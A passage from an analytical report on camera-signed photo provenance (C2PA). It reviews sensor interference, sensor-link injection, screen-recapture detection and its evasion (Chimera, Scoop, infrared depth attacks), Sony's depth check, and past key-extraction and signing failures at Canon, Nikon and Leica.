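None of these experiments tested signatures, and the most capable attack worked only on CCD sensors, which makers of phones and consumer cameras have largely stopped using. Ren and colleagues saw nothing similar on CMOS cameras. CCDs are still used in surveillance, industrial inspection and medical microscopy, and the results would be directly relevant if the makers of such equipment began signing its pictures.

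CMOS sensors cannot safely be assumed immune. In 2021, Köhler and colleagues tested two CMOS cameras and could not affect either. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues affected all eight CMOS cameras they tested by attacking the transmission of the picture to the processor. Nobody seems to have worked out how finely an attacker could control a CMOS picture. *SoK* (2026), a survey of interference attacks on many kinds of machines, criticises research in the field more generally for finding vulnerable devices one at a time, and calls for more theory and more defences designed in advance.

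The attacker in these studies is usually an outsider who cannot open the camera, has to avoid attention and, in most of them, cannot see the camera's output. A forger who owns the camera has none of these limits. The owner can use an attack that works only from a few centimetres away, and can take hundreds of pictures and keep one. The remaining obstacle is that the published attacks on CMOS sensors still produce only bands, noise and misplaced rows, so an owner who wants a false scene would do better to photograph a screen.

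The short range makes this attack hard for an outsider. A stranger could in principle spoil a reporter's picture or make it look doctored, but would have to get a transmitter almost against the camera, and blocking the lens would be simpler.

Makers could also have the camera check for interference. Many sensors have a strip of cells under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to establish what black looks like. Light cannot reach these cells, so an unusually high reading suggests interference. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test. Let *n* be the ordinary noise in a covered cell, δ the amount that the attack adds and θ the level that triggers an alarm. The attack escapes notice in one row if *n* + δ ≤ θ. If *N*(*x*) is the probability that the noise is no greater than *x*, and the noise in different rows is independent, the probability of escaping notice in all *r* affected rows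 is

*N*(θ − δ)<sup>*r*</sup>.

If the chance of escaping in a single row were 90 percent, the chance over 100 rows would be about 1 in 38,000.

The measured results were good, though not as good as that. When Zhang and colleagues set the alarm so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, each occurred in 0.9 to 4.2 percent of frames, depending on the sensor. Some of the misses may have been frames that the interference hardly changed. The researchers could not read the covered cells on the sensors they bought, so they masked part of the picture area to imitate those cells. They report that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed the method was feasible.

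For the sensor they studied most, the rate was 2.7 percent. They calculate that the chance of missing an attack in all 30 frames of one second of video is therefore negligible. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which seems doubtful when the same signal is hitting the same sensor. The calculation also does not apply to a signed photograph, which is a single frame, and an owner can keep trying until one passes. The camera would miss about one in 37 attacked frames and raise a false alarm on about one in 37 genuine frames. That is far too many false alarms for a camera that refuses to sign after each one. The reading would be more useful if the camera recorded it as a warning for an examiner to weigh with other evidence.

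### Replacing the data on the link

Someone who replaces the data between the sensor and the processor can substitute an entire picture, rather than altering individual pixels with a radio signal. The picture can be as convincing as the best available image generator can make it. Improvements in generators make this kind of substitution more dangerous every year, though they don't help an attacker who can only produce stripes.

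*Signing Right Away*, a white paper by Yejun Jang, argues that sensor injection should be taken seriously. The standard link between sensor and processor carries raw picture data without encryption or authentication. The processor checks that the data arrive in the expected format, but the sensor signs nothing and shares no secret with it, so the processor cannot tell a genuine frame from a correctly formatted substitute. In what Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out", the device then develops and signs the substitute like any other picture.

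Neither software attestation nor the covered cells would reveal the swap, because the false picture does not have to come from the sensor.

The argument is sound in principle, because a receiver cannot authenticate a message if the sender has provided nothing to authenticate it with. Jang describes the weakness as practical and points out that equipment for converting video into the link's format is openly on sale, but reports no test on a device that signs its pictures. It is therefore unclear how easily a forger could exploit the weakness in a particular phone or camera. A real product's processor configures its own sensor and expects particular responses from it, so a forger would have to do engineering that the paper does not cover.

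There is some experimental evidence that the link itself is weak. Jiang and colleagues cite 2021 work by Oyama and colleagues, who connected directly to such a link and introduced faults into the picture data. Oyama's group wanted to trigger hidden behaviour in an image-recognition system and did not try to supply a believable scene.

As a remedy, Jang proposes that the sensor and processor prove their identities to each other. The sensor would then encrypt and number each frame and attach a code that exposes any change. A trusted execution environment would handle the remaining processing and the signing, so the operating system would never have access to an unsigned picture.

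Jang's prototype tested only a small part of this. It computed the code that exposes changes, which took about ten million clock cycles for each frame. Video at 30 frames a second would need 300 million cycles a second, more than the test hardware could manage, and Jang concluded that the job needs dedicated circuits. This is mainly a problem for video, because at 100 million cycles a second the code for a single photograph would take a tenth of a second. The encrypted link, the protected processing and the C2PA signing are planned for later stages, so the "unbreakable" link to reality described in the paper is still an ambition. Other designs avoid the exposed link by signing the image inside the sensor.

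### How identity checks deal with injected pictures

Injected camera feeds are already a recognised form of fraud in remote identity checks. For these checks, a bank or public agency asks a customer to film their face, and often an identity document, with a phone or laptop. A fraudster can hold a mask or a screen up to the camera (a presentation attack) or bypass the camera and feed prepared video to the checking software (an injection attack).

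Standards bodies treat presentation attacks and injection attacks as separate problems. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers how to detect presentation attacks. In 2024 CEN, the European standards body, published a technical specification for evaluating how well systems detect injected biometric data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addressed injected media in the 2025 revision of its digital identity guidelines.

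Identity fraud with injected camera feeds is common partly because it can be done entirely in software. On an ordinary laptop, a program can present itself to other programs as a camera, and a bank's web page has little way to tell the difference. A well-designed signing camera prevents this because its approved software takes pictures from one physical connection and the key signs only for that software. A forger has to alter the hardware, find a flaw in the software, or find a camera that accepts image files made elsewhere. Counts of injected feeds in identity fraud are therefore very weak evidence of how often anyone attacks the sensor link of a signing camera. Phones that sign through an ordinary app are harder to fool than a laptop but easier than a signing camera, to a degree that depends on how well the phone can verify the app and the system it runs on.

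Testing for injection separately would also work well for cameras that sign their pictures. A camera can resist every attack through its lens and still accept substituted data behind it, so testing one defence doesn't show whether the other works. C2PA could add both tests to its certification programme, which so far relies largely on makers' own declarations.

An identity service also deals with the customer live, so it can ask for an unpredictable movement and reject a response that comes late or looks wrong. An editor who receives a signed picture a week after the event can't run this kind of test.

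## Laboratory tests of photographs taken of screens and prints

Photographing a screen takes no access to a camera's wiring and no knowledge of electronics, and a screen can show anything an image generator can produce. Sony acknowledges in *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a web page for news organisations, that a signature alone cannot show whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a picture on a high-definition monitor. Unless the camera measured something else at the same moment, a forger has to fool only the people and software that examine the picture.

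### Why the signature stays valid

A camera records a scene as a flat image, so information about distance is lost before signing begins. If a street and a screen showing that street produced identical sensor readings, the camera would compute the same results from both, and the hash, certificate, attestation and timestamp would all pass validation. In practice the two files would differ slightly, but the validator has no photograph of the real street to compare with the file it receives.

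An examiner can look for signs of a screen in the picture itself, or the camera's maker can have the camera take another measurement during the exposure and sign that too.

*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Liu also led the work on ProvCam, the tamper-resistant camera module, which does not protect against someone pointing it at a television. *Scoop* considers whether a signed time and place would be enough to expose a recapture. Sometimes they would, for instance if a picture of a midday rally had a midnight timestamp. But many pictures imply no particular time or place, and satellite positioning does not work indoors and is cheap to fake.

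Liu and colleagues distinguish between full and partial recapture. In a full recapture, every pixel comes from the screen, projection or print. In a partial recapture, something real is also in the frame, such as a person standing in front of a large screen that shows a famous place. Either kind is misleading if a viewer cannot see that there is a screen. A photograph of a living room with a television in the corner is harmless because anyone can see the television.

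A misleading recapture is malicious only if someone made the displayed picture to deceive. If a fan fills the frame with live television coverage of a match, viewers may think the fan was in the stadium, but nobody has forged anything. In the researchers' example of an attack, they digitally removed a wallet from a photograph, then displayed the edited picture and photographed it. Software cannot determine intent from a file, so the researchers aim to detect misleading recaptures and leave the viewer to judge which are malicious.

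Fraudsters who held screens up to identity checks had no reason to use recapture on the public, because they could simply publish the fake file. Signing cameras change this, because a recaptured fake carries a real camera's signature. However, someone has to set up each recaptured picture physically, whereas software can produce thousands of unsigned fakes.

### Whether people notice

Liu and colleagues tested whether people can spot a recapture by showing 43 participants 16 photographs, eight of them originals and eight full recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. Participants labelled each one "original" or "recaptured" and got 50.15 percent right on average (95 percent confidence interval 45.9 to 54.4 percent), about what random guessing would produce. Most participants said they had no confidence in their answers.

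Participants correctly identified 44.2 percent of the recaptures. Liu and colleagues also list a false-positive rate of 56.1 percent, but the overall score comes to 50.15 percent only if 56.1 percent is the share of originals that participants judged correctly. If so, participants labeled about 44 percent of both the recaptures and the originals as "recaptured", and so did no better than chance at telling them apart.

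All 43 participants were students at one university, with an average age of 24. They used the same 14-inch laptop, whose screen cannot show every pixel of a modern phone photograph at once, so some traces of the television may not have been visible. Each participant worked alone in an empty room and received a $10 gift card whatever their score, which gave them little reason to look hard.

The researchers also chose the sixteen photographs, aiming for varied lighting, distance and complexity. The confidence interval is an estimate of how students like those tested would do with the same sixteen. It is weak evidence about other pictures or about a picture editor who zooms in. The study did not cover prints, projections or partial recaptures.

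However, the participants knew that some of the photographs were recaptures and had just read a definition of the term. Someone scrolling past a signed photograph gets no such warning. It seems safe to conclude that a good recapture can look ordinary to an untrained viewer at normal size, and that a newsroom should not count on its readers to notice.

### The traces that a screen leaves

Software can examine a picture more closely than a person does. When a camera photographs a screen, the sensor's grid of light-sensitive cells samples the screen's grid of pixels, and the camera records a coarse pattern that exists in neither grid. This is moiré, the rippling people often see when they photograph a computer monitor. If 1.05 screen pixels fall on each sensor cell, the grids' alignment shifts from cell to cell, and the pattern repeats every 1/(1.05 − 1) = 20 cells.

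Recapture also softens edges and loses fine texture, because the display and the lens each blur the picture a little. Colours shift because the screen cannot reproduce them all exactly and the camera processes them again. Researchers train neural networks to recognise combinations of these traces, and some published detectors have been right more than 95 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues doubt that such detectors can keep up with new screens. The moiré depends on the display panel, so a network may need examples from each panel, and manufacturers constantly release new panels. Prints and projections require separate training.

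### Fakes made to pass two kinds of detector

A recaptured fake may carry traces of both its generation and its recapture. A deepfake detector, which looks for statistical patterns typical of generated images, may recognise it, and so may a recapture detector, which looks for signs that a picture was photographed from a screen. In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) set out to evade both kinds of detector.

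A given screen and camera distort pictures in predictable ways, so Park and colleagues altered the displayed pictures in advance to partly cancel the distortions. They had no access to the detectors' inner workings, and they did not retouch the photographs, because any later change would break a signature. They assumed the signing would work and tested only whether the photographs passed the detectors.

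They tried three recapture detectors. TwoB_DCT, a neural network from 2023, combines evidence of lost detail with evidence of colour distortion. TwoB_DWT is a variant that analyses the detail differently, and MoireDet looks for moiré. With an iPhone 12 and a laptop screen, the results were as follows:

| Recapture detector | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | Plain recaptures of fakes detected | Chimera recaptures of fakes detected |
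|---|---|---|---|
| TwoB_DCT | 17.3% | 96.3% | 47.2% |
| TwoB_DWT | 13.3% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| MoireDet | 7.8% | 81.0% | 4.5% |

All three detectors worked well on plain recaptures, but MoireDet missed more than nineteen in twenty of the Chimera pictures. The detectors also flagged between one in thirteen and one in six genuine pictures (left-hand column), which would be a problem for a newsroom even without an attack.

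FatFormer, one of the two deepfake detectors, recognised 96 percent of the fakes in their original files, 72 percent after plain recapture and 66 percent after Chimera. The other, UnivDetect, recognised only 42 percent of the original files, 28 percent after plain recapture and 37 percent after Chimera, so a forger would have done better against it with an ordinary photograph of the screen. Most of the drop in deepfake detection came from recapture itself rather than from the researchers' changes to the picture.

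Park and colleagues then measured how many fakes passed both FatFormer and TwoB_DCT. Fewer than 1 percent of plain recaptures did, compared with about 14 percent of Chimera fakes in the forger's best case. That is roughly what we would expect if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. In the iPhone test, 53 percent of the Chimera fakes escaped TwoB_DCT and 34 percent escaped FatFormer, so independent mistakes would let about 18 percent (0.53 × 0.34) escape both.

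A forger with only one attempt would probably fail. One who could test pictures against similar detectors before releasing them could discard the failures. If each new picture had an independent 14 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass would be 1 − 0.86<sup>10</sup>, or 78 percent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a picture that fails once will probably fail again if it has changed little.

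The evidence is also narrow. The main test used pictures of horses, churches and cats from StyleGAN2, a generator from around 2020. On another set of images, all generated faces, Chimera reduced detection of recaptures by 12 to 53 percentage points, depending on the detector and its training. Chimera must be fitted to one combination of screen and camera, using at least several hundred practice recaptures, and it sometimes leaves visible flaws. Park and colleagues suggest that a camera could check for an abnormal number of recaptures, though they expect later methods to need far fewer.

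They also think the remaining flaws might allow someone to build a reliable detector, but their own attempt had limited success. A detector they retrained on Chimera pictures detected those from the same screen but not those from a different one.

Better image generators do nothing to hide the moiré and blur, which come from the screen and the camera. They could weaken deepfake detectors, which depend on flaws that the developers of generators are trying to remove. UnivDetect already missed more than half of the fakes from an old generator. If deepfake detectors stopped working, the share of Chimera fakes that passed both detectors would rise to the share that passed TwoB_DCT alone, which was 53 percent in the iPhone test. An examiner would then have to rely on traces of the screen, which Chimera is designed to remove.

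### Comparing measured depth with the depth in the picture

Park and colleagues expected depth sensing to defeat their attack, because a recaptured picture is a photograph of a flat surface, however well the forger has prepared it. Liu and colleagues built a detector, Scoop, on this principle. It uses the time-of-flight sensor found in some phones, which emits infrared light and measures how long the light takes to return. If the light returns after a time *t*, the surface is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Light takes about 13 billionths of a second to travel to a wall two metres away and back.

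Flatness alone doesn't show that a photograph is a recapture, since walls, floors and tabletops are flat too. Scoop therefore also estimates the depth the picture implies, using a neural network trained on photographs with known distances to assign a distance to every pixel of an ordinary photograph. Such networks can mistake a displayed scene for a real one, much as people do. When Liu and colleagues photographed a television, the networks they tried found only a flat surface if the frame was in view, but every network found depth in the displayed scene if the frame was out of shot.

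Scoop exploits that mistake. When someone photographs a bare wall, the sensor and the network both detect a flat surface, and when someone photographs a furnished room, both detect depth. If the room is on a television, the sensor measures a flat surface but the network infers a room with depth, and Scoop reports the mismatch.

Scoop compares the sensor's readings with the network's estimates region by region, because the network usually gets the shape of a single object right but misjudges distances across a whole scene. It divides the readings into continuous surfaces and checks whether the estimates for the same pixels also form one surface. If they don't, it applies a looser test, such as whether one surface accounts for 90 percent of the region. If that fails, it tries to fit one shape to the other by moving and turning it, without changing its size. Scoop marks a region in red if it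 fails every test, and the viewer decides how to interpret it.

The camera has to include the depth readings in the signed provenance record. When someone edits the picture, Liu and colleagues would allow the software only to remove depth data. Cropping the picture crops the depth readings, and pasting in an object sets the readings behind it to zero. This leaves a flat patch in the depth data where the object was pasted, which Scoop can detect.

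### How well Scoop worked

Existing collections of pictures with depth readings contained few or no recaptures, so Liu and colleagues made their own collection of 122 scenes, 78 of which they classed as recaptures and 44 as ordinary. The recaptures include televisions, projections and life-size printed figures, and a few of the ordinary scenes contain a recognisable screen. The researchers took a photograph and a ten-second video of each scene with both an iPhone 14 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. They used their own software on both phones, so the results don't show whether Apple checks for recapture.

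| Phone | Recaptures detected | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | 0.02% (as published) |
| iPhone 14 Pro, coarser depth readings | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The detection figures are the shares of recaptures that Scoop caught and don't account for false alarms, though Liu and colleagues sometimes call them "accuracy". They correspond to 73, 70 and 57 of 77 recaptures, and 17.78 percent corresponds to 8 of 45 ordinary scenes. One scene seems to have changed category between the description and the count.

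The figure of 0.02 percent can't be right, because a single false alarm among 45 scenes is 2.2 percent. The most likely explanation is that someone added a percent sign to the fraction, 0.022. A rate of 0.02 percent would also be hard to reconcile with Scoop's results on the pictures from the viewer study, where the iPhone version caught all eight recaptures but wrongly flagged one of the eight originals.

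Even the corrected figure, one false alarm in 45, is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 12 percent. That range holds only if the researchers' scenes are a random sample of what people photograph, which they are not.

The Samsung's low depth resolution may account for many of its false alarms. When Liu and colleagues reduced the iPhone's depth resolution to roughly the Samsung's, the iPhone's false alarm rate rose to 17.78 percent, the same as the Samsung's, while detection hardly fell. The network often detects slight relief in a mostly flat scene, but a coarse depth reading misses it.

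The Samsung missed so many recaptures for reasons other than low resolution. Its depth sensor compares the phase of outgoing and returning light instead of timing the light directly, which makes it more prone to error when light bounces around a room. It did badly with the most reflective television. In scenes that mixed displays with real objects, it caught fewer than half as many recaptures as the iPhone. The researchers also had to align the sensor with the phone's camera by hand, whereas Apple does this at the factory.

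Scoop was too slow for a busy picture desk. Its comparison took 69 seconds on average for an iPhone photograph, and much longer for some, although the code was not optimised. At the average speed, one processor core would need eight days to process 10,000 photographs. The depth readings added about 27 percent to the size of an iPhone photograph.

Liu and colleagues excluded several kinds of scene from their claims:

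- Shaped displays. If a forger puts a false picture on an object with the right physical shape, the measured and implied depths agree. The object would have to be life-size and fairly detailed.
- Anything more than about 8 metres away, which is as far as the phones' sensors could measure. The researchers argue that a screen large enough to fill the frame from that distance would be very expensive.
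- Flat subjects. A signed contract is flat, and so is a screen showing an altered contract, so there is no disagreement for Scoop to find.

The third exclusion matters a good deal outside journalism because insurers and courts often want photographs of documents, and a depth check cannot help with those. The range limit probably leaves honest pictures unverified more often than it lets forgeries through, because a forger's screen is usually close to the camera, while press photographers often cover things farther away.

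Scoop's design also assumes that nobody tampers with the camera or injects data behind the lens. Part of this assumption is that the depth sensor and the camera capture the same scene.

### Showing the two sensors different things

A year later, in August 2026, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) presented an attack that broke that assumption. The depth sensor responds to infrared light and the camera makes its picture from visible light, so a scene can look different in the two. The attackers controlled separately what each sensor received. The camera recorded a displayed fake while the depth sensor measured something else with a shape that fit the fake. Both sensors worked correctly, but the depth readings no longer described the surface that the picture came from, and Scoop found no disagreement.

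The researchers focused on portraits. They could fit the false depth to an existing picture, or generate a picture to fit a given depth. Better image generators also help with this attack because of the second method, but they do not remove the traces of a screen. One variant also got past detectors that examine only the picture.

The project page for *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* shows a ten-second generated video of a person talking that passed Scoop in all 318 frames. This is strong evidence that the attack can work while the subject moves. The frames do not count as 318 separate successes, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the video gives no basis for estimating how often the attack would work with other people or scenes.

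Still, one such success shows that agreement between the two sensors cannot be treated as proof. Any detector that compares a visible picture with separately sensed infrared depth has the same weakness, so an update to Scoop's software would not fix it. A sharper infrared sensor would not help either, because it would still measure the wrong surface.

Ishizue and colleagues propose measuring depth from the same visible light as the picture, on the same sensor. Many phones already have a dual-pixel sensor, in which each pixel has two halves that receive light through opposite sides of the lens. The halves record the scene from viewpoints a few millimetres apart or less. The camera can calculate depth from the shift between the two views, and software can then check that depth against the picture.

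The defence has only one sensor, which uses only visible light, so a forger can no longer use infrared to show the depth sensor something different from what the picture sensor sees. In the researchers' experiments, the defence detected every recapture and rejected no genuine picture.

A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more photographs. If a test rejects none of 100 genuine photographs, the result is still compatible with a true false-rejection rate of nearly 3 percent. With only 20 photographs, it is compatible with a rate of about 14 percent. The researchers who designed the defence also chose the attacks used to test it. Liu and colleagues did the same with Scoop, and outsiders later found a way round it.

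The optics set another limit. For a lens focused at distance *F*, the shift between the two views of an object at distance *Z* is roughly proportional to

1/*F* − 1/*Z*.

Moving an object from 1 metre to 2 metres changes 1/*Z* by 0.5, but moving it from 50 metres to 100 metres changes 1/*Z* by only 0.01, which is fifty times smaller and so harder to measure. A dual-pixel check should therefore work best on nearby subjects such as portraits and give an editor much less information about a distant skyline. Like Scoop, it has difficulty with flat documents. A display with the right physical shape would also be a problem, because its depth would be real.

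### Sony's depth check

Sony already sells cameras that record depth information for this purpose. The company tells news organisations that the camera captures the picture and the depth on one sensor, along a single light axis, and adds the depth to the signed file. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links the check to Sony's autofocus system. If that is right, the check is more like the dual-pixel defence than like Scoop, and the infrared attack would not directly apply to it. This inference rests on the design, though, and a forger might find another way to fool the check.

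In the December 2026 edition of *Camera Authenticity Solution* for individual photographers, Sony claims that the technology can verify "a real, three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image displayed on a screen". It adds that the service does not verify whether claims about what a photograph shows are true. A staged scene, for example, also has a three-dimensional subject.

A partial recapture is harder to classify under that wording. A person in front of a screen is a real, three-dimensional subject, but the place shown behind them may be false. Scoop handles this by marking the suspicious region. It is unclear from Sony's description whether its check judges the background separately from the subject.

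Sony calls the check highly accurate but gives no rate for missed recaptures or false alarms. Liu and colleagues published their counts, so readers can notice a misplaced percent sign and work out what the results imply. Editors can't check Sony's claim this way. Before relying on it, a newsroom would want counts from an independent test that covers partial recaptures and distant scenes as well as the easy case of a television filling the frame.

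Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that the check may also be unable to make a determination in some conditions, and Sony notes that some of its cameras do not support it. A missing result is therefore not evidence of forgery, but a forger would benefit from one if editors get used to seeing them.

An ordinary C2PA validator does not report the depth result. To see it, news organisations need a subscription to Sony's own verification service. Since 2 December 2026, individual photographers have also been able to issue a report on a still picture and share it as a link. The photographer chooses what the report shows, apart from some items that Sony requires. If the depth result is optional, a reader who doesn't find it cannot tell whether the check failed, reached no decision or gave a result that the photographer left out.

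### What a warning would be worth

Suppose a picture agency receives 10,000 signed photographs, of which 1 percent are misleading recaptures. That makes 100 recaptures and 9,900 genuine photographs. If a detector catches a share *d* of the recaptures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine photographs, the chance that a flagged photograph really is a recapture is

0.01*d* / (0.01*d* + 0.99*f*).

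Scoop's published rates cannot go directly into this formula because they match counts of scenes the researchers staged, not of photographs arriving at an agency, and one of them is almost certainly a misprint. The rates in the following table are hypothetical but similar to Scoop's.

| Hypothetical detector | Recaptures flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
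|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.02% | 95 | 2 | 98% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 12% | 95 | 1,188 | 7% |
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 18% | 75 | 1,782 | 4% |

The detector's false alarm rate determines how the agency can use it. At 0.02 percent, an editor could reject flagged pictures almost automatically. At 2 percent, two out of three warnings would concern an honest photographer, and rejecting those pictures would be unfair and bad for business. The agency could still have someone check all 293 flagged pictures and call the photographers. With either of the other two detectors, staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

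Even some correct warnings would be for innocent pictures, such as the fan's photograph of a televised match, so the share of warnings that expose a forgery is lower than the figures in the last column.

The absence of a warning is more informative, at least against careless forgers. With the detector in the second row, 9,707 photographs pass and only five of them are recaptures, or about one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 before the check. That figure assumes every recapture has the same 95 percent chance of being caught. The five that pass are more likely to come from people who have studied the detector, who are also the most likely to have forged something important. Against a method like the one Ishizue and colleagues demonstrated, *d* could be close to zero, and passing the check would then be no evidence that the scene was real.

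The value of a warning also depends on how common recaptures are. If 10 percent of the photographs sent to an insurer with claims were recaptures, 84 percent of the warnings from the same second-row detector would be correct. At an agency where only one photograph in 1,000 was a recapture, fewer than 5 percent of the warnings would be correct.

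## Security failures found in dedicated cameras on sale

A forger who can copy a camera's signing key, or make the camera sign a file from elsewhere, does not need to photograph a screen, so the forgery will contain no traces of a screen. Outsiders have done both with cameras that customers already owned.

### Keys copied from Canon cameras

In 2002, nearly two decades before C2PA began, Canon sold its first kit for checking pictures from its cameras. The camera added a block of authentication data to each picture, and a news agency or an expert witness could use the kit to check whether anyone had altered the picture or its recorded time and place. The Associated Press used the system.

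In November 2010, the Moscow software company ElcomSoft announced that it had copied keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures, which Canon's verification kit accepted as original. In *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), ElcomSoft called the entire system useless. According to Computerworld, one of its sample forgeries showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon.

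The analyst behind the work, Dmitry Sklyarov, explained the weakness in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (2011), a conference talk. Canon had not used public-key signatures. Its cameras computed a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on both the data *m* and a secret key *k*:

*tag* = HMAC(*k*, *m*).

The checker computes the tag again and compares the two. This requires *k*, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Canon's kit used a smart card, presumably to hide the secret from the people doing the checking. But every camera also contained the secret, and Sklyarov copied it from there.

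In the older version of the system, all cameras of one model shared a key. From 2007, each new camera had its own key, but Sklyarov found that a key from one camera was enough to forge pictures from any other. Apparently nothing tied a key to a particular camera, so the kit accepted one camera's key on a picture that supposedly came from another. In C2PA, certificates are meant to provide that link.

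Sklyarov copied keys from ten models. In a second announcement, ElcomSoft (2010) extended the finding to every Canon camera with the feature made up to then. That claim is plausible for the newer cameras, where one key was enough, but it went too far for the older ones, since Sklyarov acknowledged that he could not yet forge pictures from models whose keys he did not have.

Canon's system had passed an outside evaluation. The website sec-certs lists a security certificate from August 2007 for the EOS-1D Mark III and its checking kit. It was issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing product security, at the second-lowest of seven levels, which considers only attackers with basic skills and equipment. Independent audits of C2PA cameras would need to be more demanding to catch the kind of failure ElcomSoft found.

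Sklyarov reported the problem to Canon in September 2010. ElcomSoft's spokeswoman told Computerworld that a senior manager had acknowledged the report by late November, but the following spring Sklyarov was still complaining that Canon had not responded. Canon did admit in a service notice, *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, that its kits could verify retouched pictures as authentic. It offered customers a support contact but no repair. Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for the models already on sale.

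Owners' earlier pictures still passed the check, but forgeries passed too, so a defence lawyer could now question any photograph that relied on the system. A spokeswoman for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service said that courts would hear legal argument if a lawyer did so.

### The same failure at Nikon

In April 2011, ElcomSoft's chief executive reported in *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) that the company had also copied the signing key from a Nikon camera. He listed nine affected models.

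Nikon chose a better design than Canon. Its cameras computed one hash for the picture and another for the accompanying data, and signed both with a private key. The checking software needed only the public key, so nobody could learn how to forge pictures by taking the software apart. But the private key was poorly protected inside the camera, so ElcomSoft could forge pictures without breaking the signature algorithm.

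The company alerted Nikon's offices in the United States, Europe and Japan, and got a standard reply telling it to contact its dealer. In July, Nikon USA issued an advisory, reproduced in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011). Nikon confirmed that "reports of a vulnerability" had appeared on other websites, but it did not confirm the vulnerability itself or offer a repair.

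Katalov had predicted this. To repair the system, Nikon would have had to redesign how its cameras stored the key, issue a new key and update the checking software to reject the old one. The updated software would also have rejected every genuine picture signed with the old key.

### Why one owner is enough

A camera that signs its pictures must hide its signing key from its own owner. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) pointed out that if cameras share a key, one owner who extracts it can defeat the protection on all of them.

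Suppose that one owner in 100,000 has both the skill and the will to copy the key, and that the maker sells 300,000 cameras. The chance that at least one owner does it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>300,000</sup>,

or about 95 percent. Individual keys would not lower that figure, but each theft would then expose the identity of only one camera. The maker could revoke that camera's certificate and leave everyone else's pictures alone. With a shared key, it has to choose between accepting the forgeries and rejecting all its customers' work.

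Makers can also limit what a thief gains from an individual key. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* (2011), Schneier, a cryptographer, recalled co-writing a paper on the problem fifteen years earlier. The paper proposed a hash chain, in which each value is the hash of the one before. After every picture, the camera would replace its key with the hash of that key and erase the old one. A thief could then work out the later keys but not the earlier ones, so pictures taken before the theft would be safe. This would protect a reporter whose camera is stolen, but it would not protect a newsroom from a dishonest owner, who could copy the first key on the day of purchase.

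### A Leica name on a home-made certificate

In 2023, Leica launched the M11-P, the first camera with Content Credentials built in. Soon afterwards, a sceptical tester made a certificate at home in the name of "Leica Camera AG" and used it to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a low-resolution toy from the 1990s. The tester also copied in details from a genuine M11-P picture. Adobe's public checking site labelled the toy's picture as coming from a Leica and displayed Leica's red logo beside it. Krawetz, the forensic analyst and critic of C2PA, demonstrated fake certificates at about the same time.

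The signature matched the file and the public key in the certificate, but only the tester had vouched that the key belonged to Leica. Under C2PA's rules, such a file should not count as trusted, because its certificate chain does not lead to a listed authority. Adobe's site apparently relied on the name on the certificate.

The demonstration therefore tested the validator and how it used its trust list. The tester did not attack the M11-P or its key, and Leica could not have prevented the result by building a more secure camera. Anyone who compared the forger's public key with Leica's would have seen the difference, so some readers objected that the chain of trust had not been broken. However, few people who see a red logo will compare public keys.

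Validators can fix this by checking every issuer against a list and withholding the logo from those not on it. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe helped found in 2019 to promote Content Credentials, stopped adding names to its interim list on 1 January 2026. C2PA's official list is replacing it. Validators may use both lists during the transition but must show which kind of certificate a picture has.

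Lists of trusted issuers can also lead to warnings about genuine pictures. A photographer uploaded an unedited picture from a genuine M11-P to the public checking site, which displayed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised and that the file might not have come from its stated source.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware, the software built into a camera, that made the Z6III its first product to support C2PA. Nikon (2025) promised that users could now "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Owners had to apply for a certificate issued by an outside company and load it through Nikon's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud.

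By 4 September, Nikon had confirmed a fault. Adam Horshack, a photographer who posts on the DPReview forum, had used a Z6III that could sign pictures to sign one from another Z6III that could not. The camera's function for combining several exposures had accepted the image without checking its origin, and the camera signed the result as its own. Nikon suspended its Authenticity Service within a day or so and apologised in a notice reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

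This was misuse of the key, since the key stayed in the camera. Sklyarov had warned Canon about the general danger in 2010. He advised the company to put the key in a chip that would never release it, and to stop cameras from running other people's software, which could otherwise use the chip to sign anything. Boing Boing objected that an owner could defeat the second measure in the same way as the first. Neither measure would have prevented Nikon's failure, because Nikon's own software passed the foreign image on for signing.

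Nikon had anticipated a similar problem. It had announced that pictures edited in the camera would not carry provenance information, and that turning on the provenance function would restrict some kinds of shooting. The function Horshack used apparently counted as shooting rather than editing.

Horshack's first signed picture came from a camera, although it showed a screenshot. Later in September, he made the Z6III sign an image of a pug flying an airliner, generated by Google's Gemini. In his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, he stressed that this was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. A detector that looks for moiré or blur would therefore have found nothing. The colours were wrong, but he attributed that to his own unfinished work, not to a limit of the flaw. Forgers who can use such a flaw benefit directly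 from improvements in image generators.

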